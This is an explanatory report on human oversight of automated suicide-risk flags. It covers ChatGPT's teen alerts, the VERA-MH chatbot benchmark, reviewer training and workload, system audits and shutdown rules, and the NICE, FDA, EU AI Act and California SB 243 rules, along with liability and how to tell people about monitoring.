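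The three-hour delay is a problem even if it fully explains the result. A parent who finds a worrying note at 9 p.m. and links the accounts immediately would get no alerts until about midnight, and those hours might be when alerts matter most. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after the Institute's review. TechRepublic reported that an earlier outside test, in November 2025, also found delays before parental controls took effect.

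The Institute also found problems with ChatGPT's automatic response. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to suggest a helpline, a specific type of professional or any other medical resource in more than one in four cases that called for one. By comparison, when the Institute tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. Those apps have far fewer users, so their staff can answer flags much as Cerebral's did.

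The Youth AI Safety Institute ran all its tests in the San Francisco Bay Area and did not measure how consistently its testers scored the replies. An outside group also cannot see flags that reviewers rejected. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the Institute asks OpenAI how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one. New laws on companion chatbots may make some of these figures public. OpenAI could publish them now, along with the share of flags that its reviewers approve.

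### When the experts disagree

Human review also depends on reviewers agreeing on what to look for. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 of its models' responses in serious mental health situations as desirable or undesirable. The experts agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Raters choosing between the two labels at random would agree about half the time.

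The clinicians rated a chatbot's replies, while OpenAI's reviewers decide whether to send a notice, and OpenAI has not published how often they agree. They may agree more often than the clinicians did, since their question is narrower. But if they disagreed as much, whether a friend heard about a user's crisis would often depend on which reviewer handled the case. OpenAI could measure agreement by having two reviewers judge the same sample of cases independently.

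VERA-MH, a free and open test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, uses detailed scoring rules to reduce such disagreement. Spring Health, a mental health company, developed it. One language model plays a person who may be suicidal, and the chatbot under test replies. Another language model then judges whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly, guided the person to human help, was supportive and kept within the limits of an AI system. It rates each point as best practice, suboptimal, potentially very harmful or not applicable.

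An automated judge is useful only if it reaches the same conclusions as clinicians. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested this with 90 simulated conversations. Three Spring Health clinicians, trained on the scoring rules, independently rated each conversation. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

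The clinicians agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.77. The main automated judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the clinicians' majority rating at an alpha of 0.81. A majority rating is more stable than any one person's and so easier to match, which means the higher figure does not show that the judge is better than a clinician. When the researchers treated the judge as one more individual rater, the overall alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone.

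Any two clinicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time, even though they had four options instead of two. The scoring rules may not be the reason for the better agreement, because the conversations were different from OpenAI's. When clinicians disagreed, the most common split was also the widest, between best practice and a high potential for harm.

The automated judges were weaker at the most important task, identifying potentially very harmful cases. The four judges tested caught between 77% and 85% of the cases that a majority of the clinicians put in that category. A company that relied on one of them to approve a new chatbot would miss roughly one serious problem in five. Repeating the test would not help much, because each judge's answers barely changed between runs. Clinicians would catch some of the missed problems if they read a random sample of the conversations that the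 judge passed.

VERA-MH can still expose common faults cheaply. According to the GPT-4o judge, the chatbots did not establish whether the person was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe in half of the 90 conversations. A developer could work on this fault before release.

The simulated people are the test's other weakness. Clinicians found their writing only somewhat realistic, and some noticed repetition. The developers instructed the models playing these people how openly to talk about suicide, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched those instructions only 37% of the time. Bentley and colleagues therefore have less confidence that the test covers people who only hint at suicidal thoughts, the people a classifier is most likely to miss.

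## What must human oversight include, and who is accountable?

Reviewing a flag helps only if the reviewer can read the original message or record, has the training and time to judge it, may overrule the software in either direction, and can offer the person some help. Someone also has to check the system as a whole, because reviewers who see only flagged cases can't tell whom the software misses. Reviewers are accountable for their own judgments, and managers are accountable for the threshold, staffing and available responses, which determine whether reviewers can judge carefully.

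### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who sees only a score or a label can do little except approve it. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths* (Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers of a series of research competitions dealt with this problem. In 2019, they argued that a yes-or-no flag is hard to act on because it picks out more people than anyone can respond to. By 2024, they were asking entrants to highlight the words behind each rating, so that a reviewer could see why the software had flagged a post. Highlighted words can still mislead without the rest of the conversation. For example, "I can't do this anymore" may be about a job, which the previous message may make clear.

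Training matters because people often decide what to do before judging the danger. *Reformulating Suicide Risk Formulation* (Pisani, Murrie and Silverman, 2015) gives the example of a first-year psychiatry resident who concludes that there are no grounds to keep a patient in hospital, and only then calls the risk "low-moderate", which justifies the decision. A reviewer with a long queue could likewise decide that there is no time to call, then choose a severity level to match.

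Written guidance may not be enough to change such habits. *Compliance with the Zero Suicide Initiative by Mental Health Clinicians*, an audit of a regional mental health service, reports that one team did very well at the kind of assessment Pisani and colleagues recommend, but the others only partly completed it. All of them still rated risk as low, medium or high, which the auditors considered outdated.

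A reviewer who gets 300 flags in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, including the time to open the record. That pressure is likely to worsen automation bias. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, says in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that people rely more on automated suggestions when a decision is urgent because they have no time to consider other information.

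Reviewers also need the authority to dismiss a flag, or every false alarm goes through. They need the authority to escalate as well, so that they can help a patient whose unflagged message worries them. Paperwork can discourage reviewers from dismissing flags even when they are allowed to. If dismissing a flag takes a written explanation and approving it takes one click, a tired reviewer will approve it. Asking for one sentence of explanation either way removes that incentive.

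A reviewer who finds real danger but can only offer a helpline number or call the police will often do too little or too much. For *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020) surveyed scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts or behavior about studies that track suicidal people by phone. Most thought an automated message was enough for someone at low or moderate risk, but 94% wanted the research team to contact anyone at high risk directly. Respondents split evenly on whether to request a police welfare check, partly because police use force more often against people from racial and ethnic minorities.

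No trial appears to have tested these conditions one at a time for suicide flags. The case for them rests on the failures that occur without them and on evidence from other kinds of automated advice.

### From a flag to a plan

Pisani and colleagues want clinicians to stop predicting whether a patient will die by suicide and to make four other judgments, each of which helps with planning:

- **Risk status** is the patient's risk compared with a named group, such as the clinic's other patients.
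- **Risk state** is the patient's risk now compared with their own risk at other times.
- **Available resources** are people and services the patient can turn to immediately in a crisis.
- **Foreseeable changes** are events that could quickly raise or lower the risk.

The patient in their teaching case is a 54-year-old man who had told his doctor that he thought nearly every day about being better off dead. His wife had had an affair, and he was drinking after work most days. In the final note, the resident judged his risk to be higher than the general population's, similar to that of other depressed outpatients, and lower than that of people the hospital usually admits. It was no higher than in recent months. His wife and his regular doctor were his main resources, but his risk could rise rapidly if his wife left or if he began thinking about suicide while drunk. The team made a plan with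 the couple for both events.

The next clinician would have learned none of this from the label "low-moderate". Pisani and colleagues also suggest naming at least two solid resources before sending someone home, and reconsidering the discharge if there aren't two. They expect clinicians to agree more often about comparisons than about absolute risk, but acknowledge that researchers still need to test this.

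Software can help with part of such a note. A forecast from health records ranks patients against each other, so it provides evidence about risk status. A classifier that reads messages can provide evidence about risk state, especially if the reviewer compares today's message with earlier ones. The reviewer usually has to talk to the person to learn about resources and coming events. The experts in the consensus study would also ask how much the person wants to die, whether they intend to act, and whether they have a plan and access to the means. The experts could not agree on which answers make someone's risk low, moderate, high or imminent.

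### Nights and the people on duty

Nock and colleagues asked experts for the longest acceptable delay after a sign of imminent risk, and 72% chose 12 hours or less. A 12-hour limit would allow a research team to leave responses unread from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. Suicidal thoughts can change within minutes, so 12 hours is better treated as a minimum standard for studies with few staff than as a target for a crisis service.

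Some studies respond much faster. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, a high-risk answer triggered an automatic message to the research team. Trained master's students then contacted the participant within 15 minutes and called the parents if another 15 minutes passed without a reply. Staff reviewed the answers three times a day between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m.

*SIMON*, a four-week phone study, ruled out responding in real time because experts have no agreed definition of acute risk and its app uploaded answers only over Wi-Fi. It planned to show participants helpline numbers repeatedly instead. This is safer than promising to monitor people and then leaving their messages unread, provided that participants know nobody is monitoring them.

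Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs even before covering vacations and sick leave. A small service could share night reviewers with other services or arrange for a crisis line to take over at night. It should not send overnight alerts to the police by default, as some school districts have done.

The work is also hard on reviewers. In its 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, NHS England asks services to support practitioners' well-being because of the work's emotional toll, but sets no limit on how many such cases one person should handle. A sensible service would let reviewers take a break after a difficult call, give them a senior clinician to consult at any hour, and offer support after a death. It would also tell them how the people they called are doing. Otherwise they may hear about a case again only when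 something has gone wrong, which could lead them to escalate everything.

### One message, from arrival to closure

In this hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man in treatment for depression writes to his clinic on a Sunday night: "Please cancel Thursday. I've put my affairs in order and you won't have to worry about me much longer." The clinic has a nurse on duty overnight and a psychiatrist on call.

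| Time | What staff do | What goes in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 9:47 p.m. | The software flags the message and pages the nurse | Message, score, threshold and software version |
| 9:52 | The nurse reads the whole conversation and the patient's chart, and writes down her own judgment before looking at the score | "Possible goodbye. Past attempt. Missed last visit." |
| 9:56 | She calls, gets no answer, and texts him with a helpline number | Both attempts to reach him |
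| 10:03 | After a second unanswered call, she phones his sister, whom he had named for this purpose | What she told the sister, and why |
| 10:11 | He calls back, and she asks about his wish to die, intent, plan and access to means | His answers, in his own words |
| 10:45 | They write a safety plan, his sister agrees to stay the night, and the psychiatrist agrees that he can remain at home | The four judgments, and who made the decision |
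| 8:00 a.m. Monday | The nurse hands the case to a day clinician by phone | Name of the clinician now responsible |
| 11:30 | The clinician sees him in person | New assessment, and whether the flag was correct |
| Day 8 | After another visit, the clinician closes the alert | Reason for closing it, and the next appointment |
| Day 90 | An analyst adds what has happened since | Attempts, hospital stays and complaints |

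At 10:03, the nurse and the psychiatrist also set a deadline of 10:20. If neither the nurse nor the sister had reached him by then, the nurse would have called emergency services, because the message read like a goodbye. With a deadline, the nurse did not have to keep deciding whether to wait longer. She told the sister only that the clinic was worried and needed to speak to him.

In her note, she rates his risk as higher than that of most of the clinic's patients because of his earlier attempt, and higher than last month because his divorce became final on Friday. She lists his sister and his psychiatrist as people he can turn to. His sister goes home on Tuesday, so the clinic plans to call him that evening.

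If he had said at 10:11 that he was moving to another city and had finally finished the paperwork, the nurse would still have asked him directly about suicide. If his answers gave no cause for concern, she could have closed the alert within minutes and recorded why. Without that record, the clinic could not later tell whether she had considered the alert carefully or never read it.

### Checks on the whole system

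Staff have to read some of the messages the software did not flag to find people it missed, as the auditors of the chatbot Ash did. Suppose a service has 20,000 unflagged messages a week, 1,000 of them with scores just below the threshold. Staff read 200 of those 1,000 at random and find six people who needed help, which suggests about 30 among the 1,000. They also read 200 of the other 19,000 and find none.

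By the rule of three, though, up to 1.5% of those 19,000 messages, or 285 a week, could be from people who needed help. If reviewers found no such messages in ten weeks of samples, the upper limit would fall to about 29 a week. Reading only the near misses takes less work, but it would never reveal a kind of message that the software consistently scores low.

Managers should log every override, in either direction, with the reason and the time the reviewer spent. A low override rate can mean that the software is good or that reviewers approve everything. To tell which, managers can slip a few old cases that senior clinicians have already judged into the queue. Reviewers who approve flags that the clinicians judged false are probably not reading them closely.

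Clinics should break down the number of alerts, the response times and the accuracy of the flags by age, sex, ethnicity and language. Accuracy is difficult to compare when the numbers are small. If ten people in a group attempted suicide and the software had flagged five of them, its true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. A single clinic may need to combine several years of data, or pool its data with other clinics, to tell whether the software works equally well for everyone. It can compare response times without waiting for rare outcomes, so it could learn within weeks whether Spanish speakers wait longer for a call.

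For each flag, the service should also record whether staff reached the person, what they offered, whether the person accepted, and whether police or a hospital became involved. If the service records only successful rescues, it cannot judge whether its responses do more good than harm.

A rule for switching the system off belongs in the plan before launch, when nobody has yet come to depend on the software. Reasonable triggers include:

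- Flags wait longer than the promised time on two nights in a row.
- The PPV falls below the threshold probability for even the mildest response, so that the flags do more harm than good.
- Sampling finds that the software misses many more people than it did in testing.
- The flags stop arriving. A service that normally gets ten in three hours would get none by chance only about once in 22,000 such periods, so the software has probably failed.

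A sudden rise in flags is harder to interpret because it could come from a software update or a local tragedy. Someone should read a sample of the flagged messages before turning the classifier off. The shutdown rule must also specify who can make that decision at 3 a.m. and how people will get help while the classifier is off, for example by having staff read every message in order of arrival.

### Guidance for clinicians

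Since 2022, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has told clinicians not to use risk scales, or categories of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. It tells them to assess what the person needs and how to keep them safe instead. NICE last reviewed the guideline in August 2024 and intended no change to practice. The guideline is not mandatory, but NICE expects professionals to take it fully into account.

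NHS England goes further, calling such categories "unacceptable" and asking services to remove them from their record systems. One reason it gives is the "low-risk paradox". Of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact.

As with the VA's ratings, a large low-risk group can account for many of the deaths even if the ratings are somewhat informative, so the figure does not prove the ratings worthless. It is still a good reason not to withhold care from people rated low. Critics have also found shortcomings in the evidence review behind the NICE rules.

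A hospital that followed the NICE guideline could not use a flag to decide who gets treatment. Using a flag to prompt a conversation, on top of the care everyone receives, seems closer to the guideline's purpose. A strict reader could still object that the flag comes from a tool that predicts suicide.

US hospitals face almost the opposite rule on records. The Joint Commission, which accredits them, requires staff to document each at-risk patient's overall level of risk and a plan to reduce it. The Joint Commission's *Reducing the Risk for Suicide* also requires hospitals to screen, with a validated tool, everyone they treat primarily for a behavioral health condition, to assess those who screen positive, and to plan their follow-up care. Moura (2025), in *Suicide Prevention Month*, reports that this goal took effect on January 1, 2026, while behavioral health organizations remain under an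 older goal, which the Joint Commission says requires them to screen everyone aged 12 or over. A hospital might meet the documentation rule by recording the comparisons Pisani and colleagues recommend, which would give the next clinician more information than the label "moderate".

*Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), from the independent US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), covers a different population, adults with no diagnosed mental disorder and no recognizable signs of depression or suicide risk. The panel recommends screening them for depression but finds too little evidence to recommend for or against screening for suicide risk. It lists unneeded treatment, anxiety, labeling and stigma as possible harms of a false positive. In practice, the two kinds of screening overlap when clinicians use the PHQ-9.

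### Laws about the software

Under the FDA's guidance, decision-support software is not a medical device, and so is not subject to the agency's device rules, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals from sensors, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a health professional's decision without directing it, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. For the last condition, the FDA recommends describing the data and validation studies in plain language and telling the user when patient information is missing.

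The FDA's examples do not include suicide, but some are similar. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules on software that forecasts heart attacks and similar events from standard facts about the patient, as long as a professional considers the result. If the same software predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA would oversee it as a device. In the FDA's view, a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent alert. A 12-month suicide forecast resembles the first example, and an alert that someone is in danger tonight resembles the second. The guidance does not define "time-critical", so the regulatory status of a 30-day forecast is unclear.

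Software that gives recommendations directly to patients or caregivers also meets the definition of a device, although other FDA policies exempt many low-risk products. The agency revised the guidance twice in January 2026. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the main revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation", but *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental change.

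Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, here the developer, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

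Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems include medical devices that need outside certification and systems that triage emergency patients. A chatbot's helpline banner probably falls outside both groups. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally set to apply from August 2, 2026, with an extra year for medical devices and other regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to as late as December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively, so providers need to check the amended text before relying on either set of dates.

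California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 1, 2026. Operators must have a published protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and must refer users who express them to crisis services. From July 1, 2027, they must also report to the state annually. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York has had a similar requirement for detection and referral since November 2025, but neither law requires a person to read the conversation.

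Krishnan and colleagues argue that such laws are starting to require companies to distinguish between degrees of risk. The phrase they quote from the California law, "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", does not clearly require this, because a company could claim that a well-tested yes-or-no classifier meets it.

| Rule | Force | Role of human review |
|---|---|---|
| NICE | Advisory | Clinicians assess needs, and no risk tool decides who gets care |
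| NHS England | Guidance whose adoption regulators monitor | As above, with no risk categories in records |
| Joint Commission | Accreditation standard | Staff assess positive screens and document a risk level |
| USPSTF | Advisory | Clinicians use their own judgment about whether to screen |
| FDA | Nonbinding reading of a binding law | Software that professionals cannot review independently is a device |
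| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding once it applies | Required for high-risk systems |
| California SB 243 | Binding | Not required |

### Does a recorded flag create a duty to act?

Lawyers for a bereaved family can argue that a flag proves the organization knew about the danger. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that its moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the company had neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

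The opposing argument is that a flag is weak evidence about any one person, so a duty to intervene after every flag would mean intervening with thousands of people in no danger. The size of the risk and the period it covers both matter. In *Rabone v Pennine Care* (2012), the UK Supreme Court found that a hospital trust had failed its duty to protect a voluntary patient it allowed home for a weekend. An expert had put her risk of suicide at about 5% on the day she left, and the court considered that a real and immediate risk. By comparison, a flag with a PPV of 5% over a year corresponds to an average risk of about 0.014% a day.

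If an organization has undertaken to review flags, it is reasonable to hold that a flag creates a duty to review it, and that what the reviewer learns determines whether there is a duty to do more. Courts in different countries may not agree. Under this approach, a reviewer who read the message, called the person and recorded a sensible reason for the decision would be in a much stronger position than one who ignored the flag, even if the person later died.

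Fear of liability, which was common in the Boston focus groups on suicide alerts, may already be distorting decisions. Some experts in the consensus study thought that making participants promise to call a hotline would protect the institution more than the participant. NHS England acknowledges that practitioners feel pressured by superiors and legal worries to sort patients by risk, but calls it a myth that doing so minimizes liability. Its guidance cites no court cases to support that claim.

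None of this shows how often fear of a lawsuit leads to an unneeded hospital stay. Researchers could investigate by comparing patients just above and just below an alert threshold, whose real risks are nearly the same. If admissions jumped at the threshold, the flag would be the likely cause. Researchers would then have to interview clinicians to learn whether fear of a lawsuit or trust in the software led to the extra admissions.

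Liability can also discourage organizations from scanning for suicidal messages, because one that never scans has no log of flags for a court to examine. Laws that require detection, such as SB 243, reduce this advantage of not scanning. Basing liability on whether the response was reasonable, instead of whether a flag existed, would reduce it further.

### What to tell people about monitoring

The experts surveyed by Nock and colleagues agreed on ten things researchers should tell participants before monitoring begins. All of them wanted participants to know who can see their data, that an answer may lead staff to intervene and break confidentiality, and that they should not rely on the study to keep them alive. At least 90% also wanted participants to know how often someone checks the answers, that the technology can fail, and whom to contact in a crisis. The same proportion or more wanted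 them told what staff might disclose to others, when researchers could end someone's participation, and that a worrying answer does not automatically lead to a hospital stay.

Only 76% wanted researchers to explain exactly what monitoring and interventions would take place, because some feared that participants who knew the details might get around them. A clinic or school could be tempted to say as little as possible for the same reason, but a person who learns about the monitoring only when police arrive is unlikely to trust the service again. NHS England tells practitioners to explain the limits of confidentiality early and notes that fear of hospitalization often stops people from disclosing suicidal feelings.

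*Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* warns that participants may stop reporting self-harm if researchers contact them after every report. Contact is easier to justify after a high rating of suicidal intent. A service can make the same distinction and tell people in advance what will prompt contact.

Consent works differently outside research. Hospitals often run forecasts on existing records without asking each patient, and chatbot users may accept monitoring as part of terms they never read. A short notice where people type would inform more of them than a paragraph in a privacy policy. For a US clinic with daytime reviewers, it might read:

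"Software checks messages here for signs that someone may be in danger. From 8 a.m. to 10 p.m., a nurse reads the messages it picks out, usually within 15 minutes, and may call you. If we think your life is in immediate danger and can't reach you, we may call the person you named or emergency services. Telling us about suicidal thoughts does not automatically mean going to hospital. The software can miss things, and nobody reads messages overnight, so if you need help now, call or text 988."
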